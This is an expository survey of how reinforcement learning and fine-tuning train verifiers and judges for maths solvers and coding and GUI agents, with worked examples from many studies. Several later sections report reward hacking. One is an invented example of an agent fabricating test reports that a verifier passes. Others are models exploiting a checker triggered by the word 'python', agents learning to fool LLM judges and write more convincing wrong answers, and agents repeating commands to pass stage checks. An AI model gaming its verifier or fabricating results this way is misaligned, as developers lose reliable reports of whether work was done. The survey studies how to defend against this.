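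Training has a clearer effect on cost. With MiniMax, the score-only version matched the untrained model and cut the extra cost from 20% to 5%. With DeepSeek, where both used the same threshold, the extra cost fell from 17% to 11%, but the score-only version solved slightly fewer tasks.

One experiment on the 202 tasks tested the decision to intervene separately from the choice of action. The small model only decided when to ask for candidate actions, and MiniMax chose among them. At a threshold of 0.2, the agent solved 73.3% of the tasks with the trained small model and 71.1% with the untrained one, although both intervened at about 5% of steps. At a threshold of 0.3, it solved 72.6% and 70.1%, respectively. This suggests that training helped the small model pick better moments to intervene, but the difference is only four or five tasks, which is within the margin of error.

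The timing of checks seems to matter more than their number. In an earlier trial without a trained verifier, Zou and colleagues had MiniMax compare five possible actions only when it was about to finish, which was 4% of steps. The agent solved 76.6% of the tasks. When it checked every fifth step instead, it made five times as many checks and solved 75.0%. A plausible reason is that the agent can often repair earlier mistakes, but stopping too early ends the run. Each result comes from a single pass through the benchmark.

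Checks can also disrupt the agent's work. When Zou and colleagues asked MiniMax for varied proposals and told it that a verifier would choose among them, MiniMax solved only about 70% of the tasks.

The trained model did worse when it had to choose every action. The agent solved 68.5% of the 202 tasks without a verifier and 67.2% when the score-only version made every choice. Zou and colleagues suggest the training data may be responsible. The verifier learned from clearly different actions by several models, but in use it has to compare one agent's proposals, which may differ only in small details.

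## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to verify?

The verifiers in the previous section learned from fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a verifier writes its own reasoning about a candidate (a solution, a proof or an agent's run), gives a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches a known label. Nobody has to write example reasoning, because training makes the reasoning that precedes correct verdicts more common. Most of the evidence on this method comes from mathematics.

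### From a verdict to an update

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, train a verifier of mathematics solutions with a very simple reward:

r = +1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 if it does not.

They turn these rewards into training updates with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method. The verifier judges the same candidate G times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

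Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's *advantage*.

Suppose a solution contains a mistake, and the verifier judges it four times.

| Attempt | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −1 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Incorrect | +1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Correct | −1 | −0.58 |
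| 4 | Correct | −1 | −0.58 |

The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Training makes the text of attempt 2 more likely and the text of the other three less likely. If all four verdicts were the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this solution. Zhang and colleagues use groups of eight and discard any group in which the verdicts are all correct or all incorrect.

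GRPO also limits how far one group can change the model. For each token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making a token more than 20% likelier brings no further gain.

*Heimdall* (2025), an early verifier trained by reinforcement learning, reached 94.5% accuracy judging solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It generally did worse on the 2025 problems.

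A model is more likely to earn a reward by luck for a verdict than for an answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right, but a random verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is right half the time. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a false statement that precedes a correct verdict becomes more likely.

### The trap of unbalanced data

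Suppose 80% of the candidates in the training data are correct, and a verdict earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A verifier that always answers "correct" earns 0.8 on average. One that passes 80% of the correct candidates and rejects 75% of the incorrect ones earns

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.79.

The second verifier is useful but earns slightly less than the first, which doesn't need to read anything. If half the candidates were correct, the second would earn 0.775 and the first only 0.5.

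Comparing verdicts within a group doesn't solve this. Four out of five groups still push the model towards answering "correct", and a model that can't yet tell good candidates from bad ones will follow the majority. Once it answers "correct" every time, all the verdicts in each group earn the same reward, so the advantages are zero and training stalls.

The imbalance can also reverse during training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to judge their own answers to mathematics problems. Often, most of these answers are wrong early in training and right later, so they put equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in every batch. They also leave out problems for which all the model's answers are wrong, and spread each batch over many questions.

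As in supervised fine-tuning, a verifier trained on balanced data can still use how hard a question looks to guess whether a solution is correct. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues sample eight solutions to each question and drop the question if all eight are correct or all eight are wrong.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Even with balanced data, a verifier can earn full reward for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek encountered this problem when they trained a verifier for written proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).

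The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then predicts the score. If the mathematician's score is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the response has the required format.

Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematician gave it a 0. A verifier might miss the division, object to a valid inequality, and also give a 0. It would still earn the full reward, and training would make such false objections more likely.

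Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques too, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those grades. It checks whether the problems in a critique are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, the score is right but the critique is worthless, so the reward is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

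This raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that this particular model scores highly. The predicted scores did not become more accurate, though better critiques are still useful to someone who wants to repair a proof.

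#### Grading a model's view of its own proof

Shao and colleagues also trained the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta),

where the proof score now comes from the verifier, and the last two terms grade the model's assessment of its own proof. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model describes the flaw accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. The model therefore does best by fixing its mistakes, but it still gains something by admitting them.

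As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to find the remaining errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks any problems it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no problems, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded. The last two rounds of training used no human labels, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

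Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier misses a flaw every time, the proof enters the training data as correct, and training on it reinforces the mistake.

Experts gave the final model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The model kept a pool of 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The score therefore reflects its skill at writing proofs and a large amount of computation, as well as its ability to verify. It doesn't show how often the verifier would pass a wrong proof.

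### Judges that can run code

Some checks are hard for a model to do in writing but easy to do with a program. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a letter written all in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose between two replies. It counted 23 Os in the first and 20 in the second, and chose the second. The judge that Xu and colleagues trained from the same model wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 Os and showed that the second reply was not all in capitals, so the judge chose the first.

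Their reward has a part for the verdict and a part for using the tool properly:

R = R_correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × T)

R_correct is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. T is 1 if the response has the right format and its code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with broken code therefore earns only 0.1. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge gets full credit only if it runs no code, which discourages unnecessary calls.

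Giving the untrained model access to Python did not help. The table shows accuracy on PPE Correctness, a set of responses to questions in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. The judge either compares two responses directly or scores each one separately. With separate scoring, the judge is right if it gives the better response the higher score.

| Qwen3-8B as judge | Comparing two responses | Scoring each separately |
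|---|---|---|
| Text only, untrained | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| With Python, untrained | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| With Python, after reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 70.3% |

The last row reflects both better judgment and better use of Python. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same data without code execution. The judge with Python did better on reasoning and on following precise instructions, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

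Xu and colleagues conclude that judges need reinforcement learning to benefit from tools. This seems right for the small Qwen models, but in their tests Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, benefited without it. Access to Python raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 78.0% when it compared responses, and from 61.9% to 67.1% when it scored them separately. A more capable model may not need this training to run calculations when they would help.

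#### Procedure or tool?

AgentV-RL combines Python with a fixed procedure for checking mathematics. The verifier goes through each solution twice. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether everything it depends on is justified, which can reveal a condition that the solution ignored. In each pass, the verifier plans its checks, carries them out one at a time, and then gives a verdict. It can run Python up to three times per pass.

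Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as a verifier, first with supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning on another 50,000. In the main test, another small model wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it gave the highest confidence score. MATH500 and Gaokao2023 are sets of mathematics problems.

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
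|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

On MATH500, the verifier gained 5.0 points without Python and another 1.6 with it, for a total of 6.6. On Gaokao2023, it gained 3.1 points without Python and another 2.3 with it. These proportions are rough. When the verifier chose among only 32 solutions on Gaokao2023, the version without Python did no better than the original model, and adding Python gained 2.6 points.

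Part of the gain without Python came from training the verifier, not from the procedure alone. When Zhang and colleagues had the original model follow the procedure without any training, it improved by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023. Training therefore accounts for at least half of the 5.5-point gain, and both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning contributed to that share.

The procedure also uses more computation, about 8,300 tokens per solution compared with 2,600 for the original model. A fairer comparison would let the original model judge each solution three times and average its scores. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a much larger gain of 25.2 points on MATH500, but they measure it against an outcome reward model that did far worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B.

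### Does learning to verify improve solving?

A model that can recognise mistakes might also make fewer of them. Chen and colleagues tested this by training one copy of a model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were correct. Both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The researchers then tested both on solving six sets of problems and on judging solutions written by a different model.

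| Qwen2.5 model | Training | Problems solved | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | – | 45.6% |
| | To solve | 20.2% | 46.0% |
| | To verify | 21.7% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | – | 59.8% |
| | To solve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| | To verify | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | – | 64.5% |
| | To solve | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| | To verify | 38.4% | 69.5% |

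Models trained to verify solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions. The largest model trained to verify averaged 1,152 tokens per solution, compared with 4,458 for the version trained to solve.

Training a model to solve problems affected its verdicts differently depending on the model's size. It barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle one's worse. But it improved the largest model's verdicts by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to verify. The largest model is an exception to the conclusion Chen and colleagues stress, that learning to solve does not teach a model to verify.

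Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to verify detects its errors sooner while solving a problem. They gave models partial solutions with planted mistakes, and the one trained to verify was the most successful at recovering and reaching the right answer. Another, simpler explanation is that learning to verify may partly be practice in solving. Training gives the model a question and a proposed answer but not the reasoning behind the answer, so an obvious way to judge it is to solve the problem again and compare.

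Chen and colleagues also alternated between training to solve and training to verify. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved an average of 22.7% of problems, compared with 20.2% after training only to solve and 21.7% after training only to verify. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 29.4%, no better than after training only to verify. The largest model reached 40.3%, compared with 38.9% after training only to solve. These averages give equal weight to each of the six problem sets, including the small AIME sets. Alternating also takes extra computation, so part of the gain may come from more training.

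The verdicts can help when a model answers each question several times. On MATH500, adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% when the model had been trained to verify, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% when the model had been trained to solve.

### From mathematics to agent runs

None of these experiments trains a verifier on agent runs. *Heimdall*, DeepSeekMath-V2 and the self-verification experiments concern mathematics. AgentV-RL also trains only on mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues briefly test it on code and factual questions. The judge by Xu and colleagues covers more subjects, but it assesses single responses.

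The results carry over to agents only if the verifier can get the evidence it needs. Training it to reason about an agent's record can't give it facts that the record leaves out, so it has to learn where to find them. It also usually can't check an agent's work by reasoning through the task itself, as it might with a sum.

The labels must also be correct. If they come from tests, as they often do for coding agents, a verifier rewarded for matching them will learn the tests' mistakes too.

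Training a verifier with GRPO requires several verdicts on the same candidate. Reading a proof doesn't change it, but a verifier that opens menus and files on a computer can change what it is inspecting, and running the agent again may not reproduce the original state.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a verifier under this restriction in *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*. (Their system is separate from the VeriCUA of Sun, Yu and colleagues.) The verifier has two parts. A *judge* lists what must be true if the agent succeeded and marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A *probe*, a second model that operates the computer, then investigates the unresolved conditions for up to two rounds. They train only the judge.

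Much of the judge's job is to choose a useful check. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, acting as the judge without special training, asked for a comparison of all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained judge asked the probe to look for a slide without notes, because one such slide was enough to show that the agent had failed.

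The judge first learned from a larger model's examples, limited to those that ended in the right verdict. During reinforcement learning, it judged each agent run only once. Its advantage formula is essentially the one in GRPO, but the mean and standard deviation come from a batch of different runs instead of repeated attempts at the same run. As a result, a right verdict on an obvious failure gets as much credit as one on a subtle failure. In GRPO, a run that the judge gets right on every attempt would contribute nothing.

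If the judge skips the probe, it gets a larger reward for a right verdict and a larger penalty for a wrong one. It therefore gains by stopping early only when the evidence it already has is good enough.

Wang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter judge on 414 runs from OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks. The benchmark's own programs supplied the labels.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels |
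|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved the checking of real agent runs, but it accounted for only 2.6 points of the 8.3-point gain. It brought the small judge level with GPT-5.4 on these tasks. The published margin of error for the final score is about 1.9 points either way. That margin appears to have been calculated as if the four verdicts on each run were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

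Access to the computer mattered more than reinforcement learning. Without the probe, the trained judge's agreement fell from 82.0% to 74.1%, about the same as the untrained judge with the probe. Part of that drop may be because "uncertain" verdicts count as wrong. The test included only runs that ended the same way all six times Wang and colleagues replayed them, so it leaves out the unstable cases that may be hardest to verify.

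## Do trained verifiers hold up on new tasks and when agents are trained against them?

The small judge matched GPT-5.4 on one benchmark of desktop tasks, where it checked runs by an agent that was not learning from its verdicts. A developer may want to use a verifier on a different agent or another kind of task, or to train an agent using the verdicts as rewards. That training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever the verifier accepts.

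### New tasks and new agents

A verifier trained on labelled runs learns whatever separated the successes from the failures in those runs, including one agent's habits as well as signs of correctness. If an agent usually fails when it skips testing, the verifier learns to mark down runs without tests. A better agent may skip tests only when the fix is trivial, and the verifier would then reject good work.

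Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, found that verifiers trained on coding benchmarks did far worse when tested on sessions with real users. Success in those sessions meant, for example, that the agent's code survived into the version the project merged. The verifiers' AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.48, no better than chance.

On the benchmarks, habits such as insufficient testing or leaving the work incomplete lowered the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points, but in real sessions their effects were smaller and less consistent. Some of the drop in the verifier's score also comes from the labels. Users sometimes delete good code or keep bad code, so even a perfect verifier would score below 1.

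Verifiers carry over much better between similar coding agents. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers for two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. They trained on each agent's own runs, runs by Claude Sonnet 4, or a mixture. The table shows AUROC on SWE-bench Verified and the share of tasks solved when the verifier chose among 32 runs.

| Training runs | Flash: AUROC | Flash: solved | Max: AUROC | Max: solved |
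|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.785 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 71.0% |
| Claude's | 0.778 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 70.6% |
| Mixed | 0.804 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 70.2% |

Training on another agent's runs lowered performance by only 0.4 points in each case. Pan and colleagues had found a larger drop, about five points, but with a much weaker agent and far fewer training runs.

Older verifiers did badly on these newer agents. Flash solves 51.6% of the tasks in a single run, and Max solves 67.0%. When the verifier from SWE-Gym chose among 32 runs, the figures were 51.2% and 65.4%, no better than picking a run at random. Yet its AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate successful runs from failed ones, was 0.776 for Flash and 0.752 for Max. The scores may have reflected how hard the task was rather than how good the run was.

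Length explains some of this failure. The SWE-Gym verifier accepts at most about 32,000 tokens, and in a separate test by Shum and colleagues, only 12.5% of runs fit within that limit. But the verifier from another project, DeepSWE, accepts 76,000 tokens, enough for most runs, yet reached only 53.2% and 66.2%.

#### Accuracy on new tasks

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can make a verifier look better than it is. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 119,000 coding runs, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 57% before training to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning.

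However, 66% of the test runs were successes, so a program that passed every run would also score 66%. The final verifier is clearly better than that, but it still passes 36% of failed runs. On tasks from R2E-Gym, the smallest of the three sources, the verifier scored 62%, while a program that passed every run would have scored 68%. The same agent produced all the runs, so the experiment tests the verifier on new tasks but not on new agents.

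A verifier's training task can also affect how well it transfers. *VerifyMAS* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to name the source of a failure directly from the record. On TRAIL, the independently collected set of agent errors, this model did worse than it had before training, while a model trained to test specific hypotheses about what went wrong improved. TrajAD had a milder loss. It still detected faulty runs in a field left out of its training but located the errors less well.

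A general model that was not trained on one agent's runs has not learned patterns specific to that agent. Kwok and colleagues tried their score-based method with two other *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and reported gains with both. In one of these tests, though, the agent used GPT-5.3-Codex, while the single-run scores for comparison came from Claude and Gemini models, so it is hard to tell how much the verifier added.

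### When the agent gets stronger

Song and colleagues found that checking helps less as the model producing the answers gets stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern. With GPT-4o as the verifier, checking helped most when the answers came from weak to medium models. After GPT-4o filtered the answers, Gemma2-9B nearly matched the larger Gemma2-27B.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. They cite a verifier without access to correct answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If it also passed 90% of correct answers from either model, keeping only the answers it passed would raise the weak model's accuracy from, say, 30% to about 55%, but the strong model's from 80% to only about 81%.

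These results concern single answers, and the evidence for agents is less clear. The final version of SWE-RM had an AUROC of 0.783 on runs by Flash, 0.768 on runs by Max and 0.748 on runs by OpenHands-LM-32B, an older and weaker agent. Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 runs added 10.4 points for Flash and 7.6 for Max. Max may have gained less partly because it had fewer failures to avoid.

### How training finds a verifier's mistakes

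When the verifier's score becomes the agent's reward, even a rare mistake can matter. In this invented example, a coding agent produces three kinds of run:

- 30% are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of them.
- 69% are ordinary failures, and the verifier passes 5% of them.
- 1% are failures that end with an invented test report, and the verifier passes all of them.

At first, the verifier passes only about 6% of all failed runs. Suppose that in each round of training, the agent learns to imitate only the runs the verifier passed, so the share of each kind of run grows or shrinks in proportion to its pass rate.

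| Round | Runs the verifier passes | Correct runs | Invented reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 96% | 4% |
| 20 | 92% | 78% | 22% |
| 40 | 97% | 31% | 69% |
| 60 | 99% | 5% | 95% |

Training first removes the ordinary failures, so the agent improves. Invented reports then slowly replace correct runs because the verifier passes them slightly more often. A developer who watched only the verifier's score would see steady progress throughout. If the verifier passed 85% of the invented reports, correct runs would replace them instead.

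Random mistakes behave differently. If a verifier passes 75% of correct runs and 20% of failed ones, and its errors have nothing to do with what the agent wrote, a correct run still earns 0.55 more on average. In general, this difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

Learning is slower when J is small and stops when J is zero. When J is negative, the model gets worse. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models tolerate less, and a Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

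A checker's mistakes do far more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In another experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly passed any answer that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, much as in the example with the 85% pass rate.

In *ARE*, an agent in training also learned to fool the language model that compared free text in an early version of the verifier, and the reward stopped measuring whether the agent had done the task. The later verifier's precision of 0.99 doesn't rule out the same problem, because it was measured on a fixed set of runs by agents that were not being trained against that verifier.

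### SWE-RM: choosing well and rewarding badly

SWE-RM studies agentic verification in training for coding agents, although Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet studied agentic verification in training. Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 runs from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. They used tests to label the runs and dropped tasks that no run had solved, because the tests for those tasks might be unfair. After further cleaning, about 100,000 runs remained. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to give YES-or-NO scores, as Pan and colleagues had done.

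They also varied the amount and mix of training data. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could do worse when they had more runs to choose from, because a single failed run with a very high score can be chosen over every successful one. Training on two successes for every failure generally worked better than training on equal numbers. This makes sense for Max, which succeeds about two-thirds of the time, so the training mix matches the runs the verifier will score.

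The finished verifier can process up to 256,000 tokens. Using it to choose among 32 runs raised the share of solved tasks from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max.

#### Two verifiers with nearly the same selection score

The most informative experiment compared two earlier verifiers, A and B. Using A to choose among runs added 4.7 percentage points, and using B added 4.5. When each verifier supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

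A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes four runs on a task, and the verifiers score them as follows.

| Run | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failed | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Failed | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both verifiers score the first run highest, so they look equally good at selection. But reinforcement learning uses all four scores. B's average score is 0.6, so training with B discourages the second run, which is correct, and encourages the third, which failed.

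AUROC can reveal this problem because it compares every correct run with every failed one. A's AUROC was 0.095 higher than B's.

A was also about three times better *calibrated*, meaning that its scores were closer to the real chance of success. If a verifier gives 100 runs a score of 0.9 and only 60 are correct, its scores in that range are 0.3 too high. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups the runs into ranges of scores and averages these gaps:

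ECE = Σ (runs in the range ÷ all runs) × |share correct − average score|

A good reward needs to separate correct runs from failed ones as well as being calibrated. Shum and colleagues argue that training on perfectly calibrated scores has the same average effect as training on the true labels, but this is too strong. If half of all runs succeed, a verifier that gives every run 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent learns nothing from it. Some poor calibration is also harmless. For example, adding 0.1 to the score of every run on a task changes nothing when training compares each run with the average for that task.

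The experiment can't show which of the two properties mattered more, because B was worse on both. The verifiers also had different training data. A learned from runs by several agents on several sources, with two successes for every failure, while B learned only from Claude's runs on one source, with four failures for every success.

#### Combining the score with tests

For the main training experiment, the researchers added SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

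- 1 + score if the run passes the tests
- 0 + score if it finishes but fails them
- −0.5 + score if it does not finish

A run that fails the tests therefore can't get a higher reward than one that passes. The score mainly separates runs with the same test result, so the agent can still learn from a task that every run fails.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with this combination solved 54.8% of the tasks, while the agent trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. The difference is 15 tasks out of 500, with one attempt at each, so chance could explain much of it. But the combination also scored higher on the other benchmarks.

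| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone was about as useful as the tests, which is a good result for a verifier that never runs the code. The poorly calibrated verifier, trained on only 5,000 runs, chose runs about as well as SWE-RM, but the agent trained with it did far worse.

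### More convincing answers

A judge without access to the correct answers can reward an agent for sounding right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou checked the answers against an answer key kept out of training.

The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead. The judge's acceptance rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points. So training on the judge's verdicts caused the false confidence.

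The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in the training. The share accepted rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge.

Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. This left room for a large gap between acceptance and accuracy, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason normally and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only about nine points. The experiment also used single answers to school problems, so it doesn't measure how quickly an agent would learn to fool a judge that can inspect files.

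When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. The problem did not develop when this kind of judge was used as the reward. But the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the model had got wrong, and a judge that can't do the task would benefit much less from answering first. For an agent's task, working out the answer first can also mean doing the whole task again.

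### Using several verifiers

Fara-1.5 adds a run to its training data only if three verifiers pass it. Filtering this way is less risky than using a verifier's score as a reward over many rounds. In the example with the invented test reports, those reports make up about 3% of the training data after one round of filtering. Repeating the process many times would bring back the risk of using the score as a reward.

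Only one of the three Fara-1.5 verifiers judges correctness, so a failed run can be accepted if that verifier wrongly marks it correct and the other two pass it.

Using several verifiers helps more if their mistakes are independent. If three verifiers each pass 10% of failed runs, independently, only one failed run in 1,000 gets past all of them. Zhou found that a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges gave much less protection. Before training, 44% of wrong answers were accepted by all three judges, compared with about 24% expected from independent judges with the same individual rates. After training, the share rose to 55%. Rewarding the model only when all three judges accepted its answer did not solve the problem.

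Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the votes of nine leading judge models together carry only about as much information as two independent votes. Combining different kinds of evidence, as SWE-RM does with tests and a trained verifier, is probably better than adding more models that read the same text.

### Retraining on the agent's newest runs

If an agent finds a new way to fool the verifier, the obvious response is to label some of the agent's new runs and retrain the verifier on them. The evidence for doing this is partly indirect. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model trained once, before reinforcement learning, became less accurate as the agent changed.

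Researchers also ran a more direct test with a judge of mathematics answers. They searched for text that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject those answers. During later training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed as eight earlier ones had. But a new search found other text that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time, so an agent trained against them could still find errors to exploit.

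New runs can also mislead a developer about which verifier is better. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a verifier that checks only one of two requirements. Suppose a shopping agent must order the right product and send it to the right address, and the verifier checks only the product. If developers test this verifier on whether the whole order was correct, its AUROC is

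(1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross,

where q is the share of failed orders that have the right product. A_own measures how well the verifier detects wrong products, and A_cross measures how well it detects the other failures.

Suppose verifier X detects every wrong product but does no better than chance on addresses, so its two values are 1 and 0.5. Verifier Y's values are both 0.7. Early in training, when q is 0.2, X scores 0.9 and Y scores 0.7. Once the agent almost always picks the right product and q reaches 0.9, X falls to 0.55 and Y still scores 0.7. A developer who replaced X with Y would have a worse product checker, and the agent could start buying wrong products again.

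Cieślak and Łubiński found this kind of damage in experiments with heart recordings, not with agents. Keeping enough examples of the older failures in the test prevented it. The same precaution seems sensible for retraining, since a verifier retrained only on the newest failures may lose the ability to detect the old ones.

### Formally checked steps

Another approach replaces some of the verifier's judgments with fixed rules. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lean proof assistant to help reward coding agents for individual parts of a run. The agent first writes a plan for the task. A language model translates the plan into Lean, with conditions that each stage must meet. For example, a stage that reproduces a bug must end with evidence that the bug occurred. The language model then assigns the agent's steps to the stages.

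The reward has three parts:

- α is 1 if the run passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails.
- β is 1 if a stage meets its conditions and −1 if it does not.
- γ is −1 if a step breaks a fixed rule and 0 otherwise.

For a step that breaks no rule, the reward is

r = α + 0.5β if the run passes, and r = α + 0.2β if it fails.

A successful stage scores 1.5 in a run that passes and −0.8 in one that fails. An unsuccessful stage scores 0.5 and −1.2 respectively, so good stages can't make a failed run score higher than a successful one. A step that breaks a rule scores at most −1, even in a run that passes.

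The stage rewards apply only when all the agent's attempts at a task fail or when at least 75% succeed. In those cases, the final result gives little or no information about which attempts were better. Otherwise, training uses only α.

The rules for γ penalize easy ways to make a run look busy, such as repeating a command or printing fixed text. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without these penalties. It solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified with them and 49.4% without them. When trained without the penalties, the model repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, apparently because repetition helped it pass the stage conditions that a language model judged.

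This is good evidence that the penalties stopped known tricks, but the agent might still find others, because the researchers wrote the rules for patterns they had already seen.

The full method also raised the 27-billion-parameter agent's score from 69.6% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 83.0% to 84.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller agent gained 20.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

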